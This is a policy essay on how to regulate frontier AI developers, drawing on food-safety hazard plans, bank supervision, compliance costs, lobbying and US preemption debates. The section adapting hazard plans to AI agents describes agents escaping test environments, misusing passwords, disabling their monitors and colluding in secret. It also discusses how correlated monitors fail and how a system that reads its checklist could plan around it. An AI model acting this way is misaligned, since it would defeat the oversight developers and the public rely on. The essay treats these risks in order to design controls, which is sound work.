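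In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In his view, inspecting frontier developers would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make their models safe and an inspector could only watch the company build them.

But a government that took this advice would still need inspectors, because companies would have reasons to break the ban. The inspectors' job would be easier than in a licensed industry, because they would only have to find out whether anyone was training a model, not judge whether it was safe.

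## Checking the company's own hazard plan instead of the model

Food companies met the limits of product testing long before AI developers did. In the 1960s Pillsbury was making meals for American astronauts, and NASA could not risk food poisoning in a space capsule. Pillsbury's scientists realised that testing a batch enough to be sure of it would use up most of the food. They worked with NASA and an Army laboratory to find a way to control the production process instead. Food regulators call the method HACCP, for hazard analysis and critical control points.

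Under HACCP, a company writes a hazard plan for its own product, and inspectors check whether the plan is sound and whether staff follow it. Officials don't need a separate rule for every food. This approach is attractive for general-purpose models because there is no agreed safety standard for them.

### Seven steps for a bottle of apple juice

In October 1996, unpasteurised apple juice from the Californian company Odwalla gave about 70 people *E. coli* infections and killed a toddler. The FDA responded with a rule, published in 2001, that makes most juice producers write hazard plans. At a plant that bottles apple juice, the seven principles of HACCP work like this:

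1. The company lists the hazards. Apples that fell on the ground may carry *E. coli* from animal droppings, and rotten ones may contain patulin, a poison that some moulds produce.
2. It picks the critical control points, the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Heating kills *E. coli* but leaves most of the patulin, so staff also have to throw out rotten apples before pressing.
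3. It sets a critical limit for each control point. For heating, FDA guidance suggests at least 160°F (71°C) for six seconds.
4. It monitors the limit, in this case with a thermometer that records the temperature continuously.
5. It decides in advance how to correct a failure. If the temperature drops, a valve sends the juice back for reheating, and staff hold any bottles they may already have filled with underheated juice.
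6. It verifies that the system works. Someone checks the thermometer against a more accurate one, a supervisor reviews the records within a week, and the company reconsiders its hazards at least once a year.
7. It keeps the records, for at least a year if the juice is refrigerated.

The FDA does not approve the plan beforehand. During a visit, an inspector looks for hazards the company has missed, compares the plan with what the workers are doing, and checks the records for days when something went wrong. The juice rule does require the treatment to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, but the company may use heat, ultraviolet light or any other method that achieves this.

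### The same steps for an AI agent

Suppose a frontier developer uses AI agents to write and test its own software. The hazard is that an agent does something nobody authorised, such as breaking into another company's computers. A hazard plan might look like this:

1. The developer lists the ways it could happen. An agent might escape its test environment, use an employee's password, or switch off the software that watches it.
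2. It picks control points that every agent has to pass through, such as the gateway between the test machines and the internet, or the system that issues passwords.
3. It sets limits. Agents may connect only to approved addresses, for example, and their passwords expire after an hour.
4. It monitors the limits by logging every connection and having a second AI model read what the agents do.
5. It decides who will stop an agent that crosses a limit, cancel its passwords, and find out what it reached.
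6. It verifies the alarms by having testers misbehave on purpose, as METR's evaluator did at Anthropic.
7. It keeps logs that the agents cannot alter.

An inspector could check much of this without judging how dangerous the model is. She could pick a date at random, ask for that day's alarms, and trace each one to the person who dealt with it. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to ask similar questions, including whether the monitoring covers the activity that matters and whether anyone reviews the alarms. An inspector who compared such a plan with the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack could have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors.

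The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, published a guide along these lines on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners review how banks use AI, particularly agents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the guide covers what a system may do, what happens if it fails, and whether its safeguards keep working. It also warns that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes. The guide does not bind banks, but it contains a useful idea for setting priorities. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains that a simple bot that can start payments may be more dangerous than a powerful model that only helps staff draft memos. An inspector can check an agent's permissions much more easily than its capabilities.

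### The missing temperature

The comparison is weakest at step 3. Microbiologists can add bacteria to juice, heat it and count the survivors. Suppose a certain temperature kills 90% of the remaining bacteria every 1.2 seconds. The fraction still alive after *t* seconds is then

10^(−*t*/1.2).

After six seconds, the fraction of bacteria surviving is 10^−5, or one in 100,000. If each litre began with 1,000 bacteria, there would be about one survivor in every 100 litres. The plant can therefore judge whether its juice is safe, at least from this hazard, by measuring temperature and time.

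No AI developer has a comparable limit. Software can record whether an agent connected to an unapproved address, but a record with no such connections shows only that the agent did not use that route. Nobody knows how many monitors or passed tests would make a break-in 100,000 times less likely. Adding safeguards does not solve this problem, because they may fail in the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of forbidden actions will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same tricks get past both.

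An AI system, unlike bacteria, might also be able to read the hazard plan. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling frontier AI, points out that a checklist fails against a system that can read it and plan around it. A developer could hide the plan from its agents, but this would be difficult if the agents help build the company's software.

The safety frameworks that California and New York require set a different kind of limit. They typically describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Such a limit shows when stronger safeguards are needed, but not whether the safeguards are strong enough.

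### What the plans achieved for juice, chicken and oysters

Some foods have no equivalent of the heating step, and their history is probably a better guide to AI than that of juice.

The juice rule has a fairly good record. Researchers counted 21 American outbreaks linked to juice from 1995 to 2005, with 1,366 illnesses. They found fewer outbreaks after the rule took effect, and some of the later ones involved producers that were exempt or had not complied. The economists Travis Minor and Matt Parrett later estimated that the rule prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. The FDA had predicted at least 6,000, though the gap may be partly because so few cases of food poisoning reach official records.

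Raw chicken is harder to make safe because the plant does not cook it. Washing, chilling and chemically treating carcasses removes only some of the salmonella. Before the Department of Agriculture phased in hazard plans for meat and poultry between 1998 and 2000, about 20% of chicken carcasses tested positive. The figure fell to around 11% in the first years of the programme, then rose to about 16% by 2005. The department introduced salmonella testing under the same rule, so no one can say how much of the early improvement came from the plans. In 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that salmonella infections in people had not declined in 15 years. But eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles also spread salmonella, so cleaner chicken could have prevented some infections without lowering the total.

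Seafood companies have needed hazard plans since December 1997, but Congress's auditors reported in 2001 that fewer than half were complying fully. The plans also clearly did not solve the problem of *Vibrio*, a bacterium that lives in seawater and can survive in oysters, which people often eat raw. By 2010, *Vibrio* infections had more than doubled at the sites where the CDC tracks them. This does not show that the plans were useless, because warmer water may explain some of the increase and people can also catch the infection through a cut.

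The most encouraging meat example involves a hazard that many companies had judged unlikely and left off their lists. In October 2002, after several outbreaks, the Department of Agriculture told every plant handling raw beef to reconsider whether *E. coli* was likely to occur there. The share of ground beef samples that tested positive for the dangerous strain fell from 0.78% in 2002 to 0.17% in 2004. The order probably helped, though companies had other reasons to improve, including a huge recall in the summer of 2002. An AI regulator could issue similar orders. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it could have told all frontier developers to add secret cooperation between agents to their hazard lists and show how they would stop it.

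Inspectors also need some power to act when a company follows its plan and the results are still bad. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, failed the department's salmonella tests three times. The department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not do this based on those tests, because the salmonella might have been in the meat when it arrived. An AI law could avoid this problem by explicitly letting officials reject a hazard plan after a serious incident.

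### When companies should write their own rules

In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three ways a government can regulate a company. The government can specify the equipment the company must use, such as a filter, or the result it must achieve, such as a maximum amount of smoke. It can also require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach, which is the theory behind hazard plans, management-based regulation.

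Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules specifying equipment work when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and that rules setting a target work when officials can measure results cheaply. Management-based regulation makes most sense when companies differ a good deal and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI's results are clearly hard to measure. It is less obvious that its developers differ enough, since there are only a few and they use broadly similar methods, but those methods change so quickly that a rule specifying them would soon be out of date. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI.

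There is some evidence that planning alone can change what companies do. In the 1990s several American states made factories write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, mostly without requiring them to carry the plans out. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that factories in these states cut their reported releases by about 30% more than similar factories elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years. Managers may have found savings they had never looked for, since wasted chemicals cost money. An AI developer might similarly find that well-controlled agents make fewer expensive mistakes, but it would gain much less from preventing rare disasters that harm outsiders.

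Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a company may write a plan to satisfy officials and then ignore it. The lack of good measurements makes this worse, because officials can't easily tell a useful plan from a merely tidy one. Even accurate records don't help if nobody acts on them. Before the 2002 beef recall, tests at a ConAgra plant in Colorado had repeatedly found *E. coli*, but the department's inspectors had not used the results.

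AI companies could produce this paperwork with little effort, since a chatbot can write a plausible hazard plan in a few minutes. Human review can also become a formality. The bank examiners' guide warns that a person who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight, and that reviewers need the skills, information and authority to stop the system. An inspector could test the review process by asking how often reviewers had said no, or by adding a few obviously bad requests to their queue.

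### Regulating the whole company

A hazard plan for agents would not cover every way a frontier developer can go wrong, so several writers would have officials look at the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan want legal duties to depend on a company's spending rather than on its models. They argue that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have an incentive not to look for those properties. Some hazards are also outside the model, such as an employee who sabotages the safety systems or a spy who steals an important algorithm. A company-level rule would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, because the developer could report at regular intervals whether it had found dangerous abilities in any of its systems.

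They expect some companies to try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting themselves up, but think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law. They admit that they have no very good answer if smaller companies learn to build dangerous models. They also leave open which duties the law should impose, partly because they may not agree among themselves. The possibilities they list run from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. The option closest to HACCP falls between these, and would require a company to adopt its own rules for managing risk and appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

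Airlines run "safety management systems" to find hazards in their operations and reduce them before they cause a crash. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, borrows the term in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) to propose an equivalent for AI, though he describes its principles rather than its parts. Independent assessors would continuously study how AI systems behave in real use, because no test before release can anticipate every task and tool. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure to the public. Companies that monitored honestly, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

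That protection would address a weakness of hazard plans, which is that careful records can become evidence against the company that kept them. But Stoica's emphasis on real use would do less to protect against an accident during testing, such as the July attack. His comparison with people also supports his case less than it seems to, because governments stop people from practising surgery until they have qualified, even though they do not imprison people for being capable of crime. Stoica himself would keep testing before release as a baseline. He also chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, and might benefit if regulators demanded more evaluation of models in use.

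Two other proposals take bank supervision as their model. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as wide powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings, and see how the developer was using its unreleased models. At first they would mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

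Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton School professors, make a similar argument in the *Wall Street Journal*. They call banks "too dynamic for one-time approval" and say that ongoing supervision like that of banks would also suit frontier AI developers. Examiners often work inside the banks they oversee, and banks tell them things that would be unsafe to make public. Industry fees could pay for an AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from politics.

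| | Whom it would cover | What it would examine | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, such as over $1 billion a year | The company's research, security and models | Left open |
| Stoica | AI systems, with duties that grow with their impact and autonomy | Mainly behaviour in real use | Independent assessors |
| Wills | Developers above a threshold such as training compute | Internal documents, staff, meetings and test results | Public officials with wide discretion |
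| Conti-Brown and Werbach | The most advanced AI developers | Confidential information from inside the company | Expert staff under politically appointed leaders |

Bank supervision differs from HACCP mainly in how much officials can demand. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how supervisors usually start by judging how well a company manages its risks, much as a food inspector reads a hazard plan. But a food inspector generally needs to show that the company broke a rule or that its product is unsafe, while a bank supervisor can tell a bank that its controls are too weak even if the bank has broken no specific rule.

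This discretion would be valuable for AI because officials don't know what the specific rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and making the rules more specific as regulators learn. But discretion can also be arbitrary, as Wills acknowledges, and companies may not know how to comply. The government's secret order against Anthropic in June illustrates these risks.

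### The record of bank supervisors

Close supervision seems to make banks safer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank gets more attention if it is among the largest in its own. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. Barr (2025), in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, cites research with similar findings to argue against proposals to cut back on examiners. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research, adds that examinations make banks admit losses sooner, and that on-site examiners learn things that are not in public data.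 It also notes that early intervention leads banks to lend less.

Supervisors have also failed badly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review led by Barr, a Federal Reserve governor. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, thinks part of the trouble is that supervision has no clear guiding principle. *Experts Everywhere (2026)*, a hostile blog post about the Wharton proposal, treats the bank failures of 2023 as proof that resident examiners do not work. That goes too far, because banks that examiners kept out of trouble go unreported. But Wills agrees with the post that foreign spies could steal AI secrets from the government.

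Banks are also easier to supervise than AI developers in two ways. They must hold capital, which absorbs losses whatever the cause, so a bank can survive some mistakes that its examiners miss. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance (2026)* proposes buffers and stress tests for the AI that developers use internally, but nobody knows how large a buffer of safeguards should be, so regulators would again lack a known limit like a safe cooking temperature. Banks also change more slowly. A bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), and a developer might replace both its agents and their monitors in that time.

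An AI supervisor would therefore need to follow the developer's logs continuously and set a deadline for resolving every serious warning. If the developer missed a deadline, it would have to stop using the affected agents until it fixed the problem. A juice plant works in much the same way, since a valve sends underheated juice back without waiting for a manager to decide whether the temperature matters.

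## Cost, influence of large firms and competition abroad

Supervisors who read a developer's logs and set a deadline for every serious warning would need salaries, and the developer would need staff to respond to the supervisors. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. Critics suspect this is why some large companies ask for regulation, and add that American rules would not bind developers in China.

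### What compliance would cost

Suppose a law on frontier AI costs each company $5 million a year for lawyers, testers and auditors, whatever the company's size. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 50% for one that takes in $10 million. The larger company could raise its prices slightly, while the smaller one would probably close or sell itself to the larger one.

Food rules also cost small businesses more, relative to sales, than large ones. Economists at the Department of Agriculture estimated in 2018 that new federal safety rules for fruit and vegetables would cost the largest farms about 0.3% of their sales and the smallest covered farms nearly 7%. Congress had anticipated this problem in its 2011 food safety law, which exempted many farms and food makers with sales under $500,000 from most of the new duties, provided they sold mainly to local customers.

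The frontier laws in California and New York use their $500 million revenue threshold in much the same way, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law is written to apply to small developers. Most AI start-ups build on someone else's model, so the company with $10 million in revenue would usually pay nothing. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, $5 million is about 0.01% of that revenue.

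Revenue is an imperfect test, though. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a very capable model and still count as a small developer in California. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, also takes spending into account. Its middle tier covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). For a company just above that line, $5 million a year would be about 1.5% of its AI budget. But the tier also requires revenue above $50 million, so it would still exclude a well-funded company with no product to sell.

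Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that computing thresholds may cover harmless systems. They can also miss capable ones, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold, and the model competed with some of the best American models of the time. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress might have to pass another law if dangerous abilities became cheaper to build.

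Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what these laws cost. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates for AI bills "notoriously unreliable" and tries asking chatbots to play compliance officers instead. The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which a chatbot wrote and nobody has verified, puts the work at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or $525,000 to $700,000 at $250 an hour. This is little better than a guess, but it would have to be too low by a factor of seven or more for the cost to reach the $5 million in the example.

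The most alarming official cost estimate is for a law about how organisations use AI. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* cites a state analysis of AB 1018 under which state agencies alone might spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bill would give people a right to appeal AI decisions and make large users pay for audits. Such a law reaches thousands of organisations, whereas a frontier law reaches perhaps half a dozen. People who would rather regulate uses than developers, as Ng and Ball would, should therefore worry about cost at least as much as their opponents do.

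Delay could cost far more than paperwork. The company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to that, waiting 30 days for approval would cost the company about $330 million, or 66 times the $5 million. It could keep selling its previous model in the meantime, but a start-up waiting for approval of its first model would have nothing to sell. An approval system therefore favours established companies even if the application is free.

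The small-firm objection is therefore weak against existing disclosure laws but much stronger against some licensing proposals. Under Jayapal's framework, companies worth less than $1 billion would also need a charter, and Broadband Breakfast reports that charter fees would fund the authority that grants them. A flat fee would burden these companies in the same way as in the $5 million example.

### Why big companies might want a licence

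In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule lets three companies overcharge 100 million customers by $3 a year each. Each company gains $100 million and could sensibly spend $10 million on lobbyists to keep the rule. No customer will hire a lobbyist to save $3, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

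Stigler thought established companies particularly valued control over who could enter their industry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

A licence to train frontier models would also control who can enter the market, so people were bound to be suspicious when Altman asked the Senate to require one in 2023. A few weeks later Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, wrote that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but not to form a cartel under government protection. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, likewise accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

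The danger that companies will sway their regulator is probably greater in AI than in restaurants. New York City has more than 20,000 restaurants, and hardly any of them could influence the health department on their own. A frontier AI regulator would oversee a handful of companies that are all much richer than the agency and employ many of the people it would want to hire.

Meat inspection is a closer parallel, because a few big packers dominated the trade. Their interest in a government stamp began well before *The Jungle*. From 1879 several European governments banned American pork, citing a parasitic worm, and Congress passed inspection laws in 1890 and 1891 largely to reopen those markets. Local butchers, who were losing business to beef shipped from Chicago in refrigerated railway cars, also tried to use inspection to their advantage. In 1889 Minnesota required every animal to be inspected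 in the state within 24 hours before slaughter, which kept Chicago beef out. The Supreme Court struck the law down the following year.

In a more recent case, several big produce trade groups withdrew their support for the bill that became the 2011 food safety law when senators added the exemption for small farms. They argued, correctly, that bacteria can contaminate produce on a farm of any size. They also stood to gain if their smallest competitors had to pay for the same precautions.

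Stigler's theory is therefore good at predicting who will lobby for a rule, but less helpful for judging whether the public should want it. Inspection helped the big packers sell pork in Germany and also kept some diseased meat off the market.

### What the AI companies have lobbied for

OpenAI has mostly opposed strict rules rather than continuing to lobby for licences, which suggests that it did not mainly want to keep out start-ups. In 2022 it told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, in a document that *Time* later published. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to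 strengthen SB 53 with monitoring rather than a licence.

Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation. It objected to the strictest parts of SB 1047, but after legislators softened them it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 a year later. It could fairly reply to Sacks that SB 53 spares small companies the main duties. But its own draft federal bill would leave only the Commerce Department and a judge with the power to halt its models.

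This record fits a different kind of capture from the one Andreessen describes. The companies have generally supported duties close to what they already do and resisted those that would let someone stop them. Thresholds protect start-ups from the rules, but they don't prevent the largest companies from keeping the rules weak. Controls on how inspectors are chosen and who pays them are better protections. In one modest example, the FRONTIER Act has Congress's auditors report each year on whether the private bodies that assess developers are still independent of the industry.

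Companies can also capture a government that regulates very little, so anyone who cites Stigler against AI regulation should also apply his argument to the lobbying against it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

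### The race with China

Huang told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained that American states might produce 50 new sets of regulations. He softened this within hours, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2024 that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". Andreessen claimed in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could have prevented some of the deaths during the delay.

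All of them have money at stake. Nvidia earns more when companies build more AI, wherever they are, and Zuckerberg was defending Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights, though by July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. This doesn't make them wrong. Delay can lead to deaths, as critics of slow drug approval have long argued. But Andreessen's conclusion depends on his belief that the catastrophic risks are imaginary. Someone who takes those risks seriously has to weigh possible deaths from delay against possible deaths from AI.

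The objection is strongest for models with open weights. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone in the United States can download them. Suppose the United States refuses a licence to an American model because it could help someone make a pathogen, and six months later a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model. Americans would then face the same danger. The American developer would have lost six months of sales, and some of its customers would have switched to the Chinese model for good.

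Food regulators can control imports at the border. The Department of Agriculture admits meat only from countries whose inspection systems it considers equivalent to its own, and its staff can turn shipments away. A foreign AI model can be downloaded within a few hours without any official seeing it. The government could still forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed foreign model, but this would have the same limits as ordering them to shut down a model.

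Six months would still give hospitals and software companies time to fix weaknesses that the new model exposed, and officials time to tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA. The objection is also much weaker against duties that don't delay a release. An inspector can check whether OpenAI is running its monitors without reducing its lead over China. Even an approval system would mainly delay sales, because a developer could continue its research while it waited.

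China also supervises its AI developers. Since August 2023, it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. These rules are mostly about political control of information, so they are not a model for biosafety, but Chinese companies have remained competitive under them.

American politicians often use competition with China to argue for a single set of rules, rather than for having none. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

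### The man with the red flag

Opponents of early regulation often cite a British law of 1865. Steam-powered road engines, some weighing 12 tons or more, were frightening horses and had caused fatal accidents. Parliament required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of them walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Railway and horse-carriage businesses, which were competing with the engines, had lobbied for strict limits.

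The rules were defensible for a 12-ton steam engine on a narrow lane, but they became absurd when engineers in Germany and France built light petrol cars, because British law treated a one-ton car as a traction engine. Parliament made the flag optional in 1878, but cars still needed a person walking ahead and had to keep to the old speed limits until 1896, when Parliament allowed 14 miles an hour. Many writers have blamed these laws for Britain's late start in making cars.

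They probably exaggerate. Nobody had a practical petrol car to sell before the late 1880s, so the law held the British car industry back for perhaps ten years rather than thirty. France also had better roads and some very good engineers. But a decade was long enough for French and German manufacturers to establish themselves while British ones could hardly use the road.

Parliament kept regulating cars after that, and in 1903 it required number plates and driving licences, which suited them much better and are still in use today. The mistake in 1865 was writing the details of one machine into a statute and then taking three decades to change them.

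A threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated in a similar way. The June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew addressed this by making its transparency and auditing duties expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the rule, but it also gives companies that dislike the rule an easy way to get rid of it, since they only have to persuade Congress not to act.

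### One model in fifty states

A restaurant sells its food at one address, so a city can inspect it without affecting anyone in another state. An AI developer usually releases the same model in all 50 states at once. If California required a safeguard that Texas forbade, the developer would have to build two versions or leave one of the states.

Food law divides this work in several ways. States can alter the FDA's model Food Code as they like. They may also run their own meat inspection if it is at least equal to federal inspection. But they cannot add to the federal rules inside a slaughterhouse that federal staff inspect, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on the treatment of sick pigs for doing so. In 2023, however, the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

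The technology industry wants federal AI rules that states cannot exceed. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most state AI laws have nothing to do with frontier developers. The frontier laws of California and New York are so similar that a company could meet most of both with one set of documents. Differences between state laws are a more serious problem for businesses that merely use AI, which frontier bills do not cover.

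Congress has considered four quite different versions of preemption in 18 months:

| | What states would lose | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Most power to regulate AI | Mainly laws that do not single out AI |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Laws on how companies develop models, for three years | Laws on how people use AI, and general laws |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, plus laws protecting children |
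| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Stricter rules |

The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. President Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The White House also opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, that would have made large developers publish safety plans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a committee without dissent and died in the state senate after a letter from the administration.

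A June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states more in return for preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it preempted state law so broadly that it would do more harm than good. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze.

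The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, then supported the bill, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the loss of state safeguards and the lack of a way for employees to report violations.

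A state that gave up its frontier law for the FRONTIER Act would get stronger rules in several respects. Fines for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which no state official can do under the frontier laws. But the July bill would also stop states from adding new rules in these areas, however much the models changed. Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Losing the ability to add rules is a real loss because state legislators have so far acted faster than Congress.

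### After the midterms

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn the ceiling into a floor, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan had not released the text. She might go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and the incoming chair of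 the House Democrats' caucus, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reports that he too wants a federal floor and would reject a ceiling.

The election made a strict federal law easier to pass through the House but did not give Democrats the power to enact one. They will be four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. His administration has so far asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. He might accept stricter duties in return for a ceiling, but that is the concession Democrats now have least reason to make.

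Lawmakers also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals, including one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January with plans for independently verified safety standards.

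Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a conference in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, who runs the industry's trade group, expected some movement but doubted it would amount to a comprehensive law.

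Delay probably hurts the industry's side more. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who has since won a seat in Utah's state senate, plans to reintroduce his bill there. Every new state law gives companies another reason to accept a federal bill, even one stricter than they would have liked in June. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
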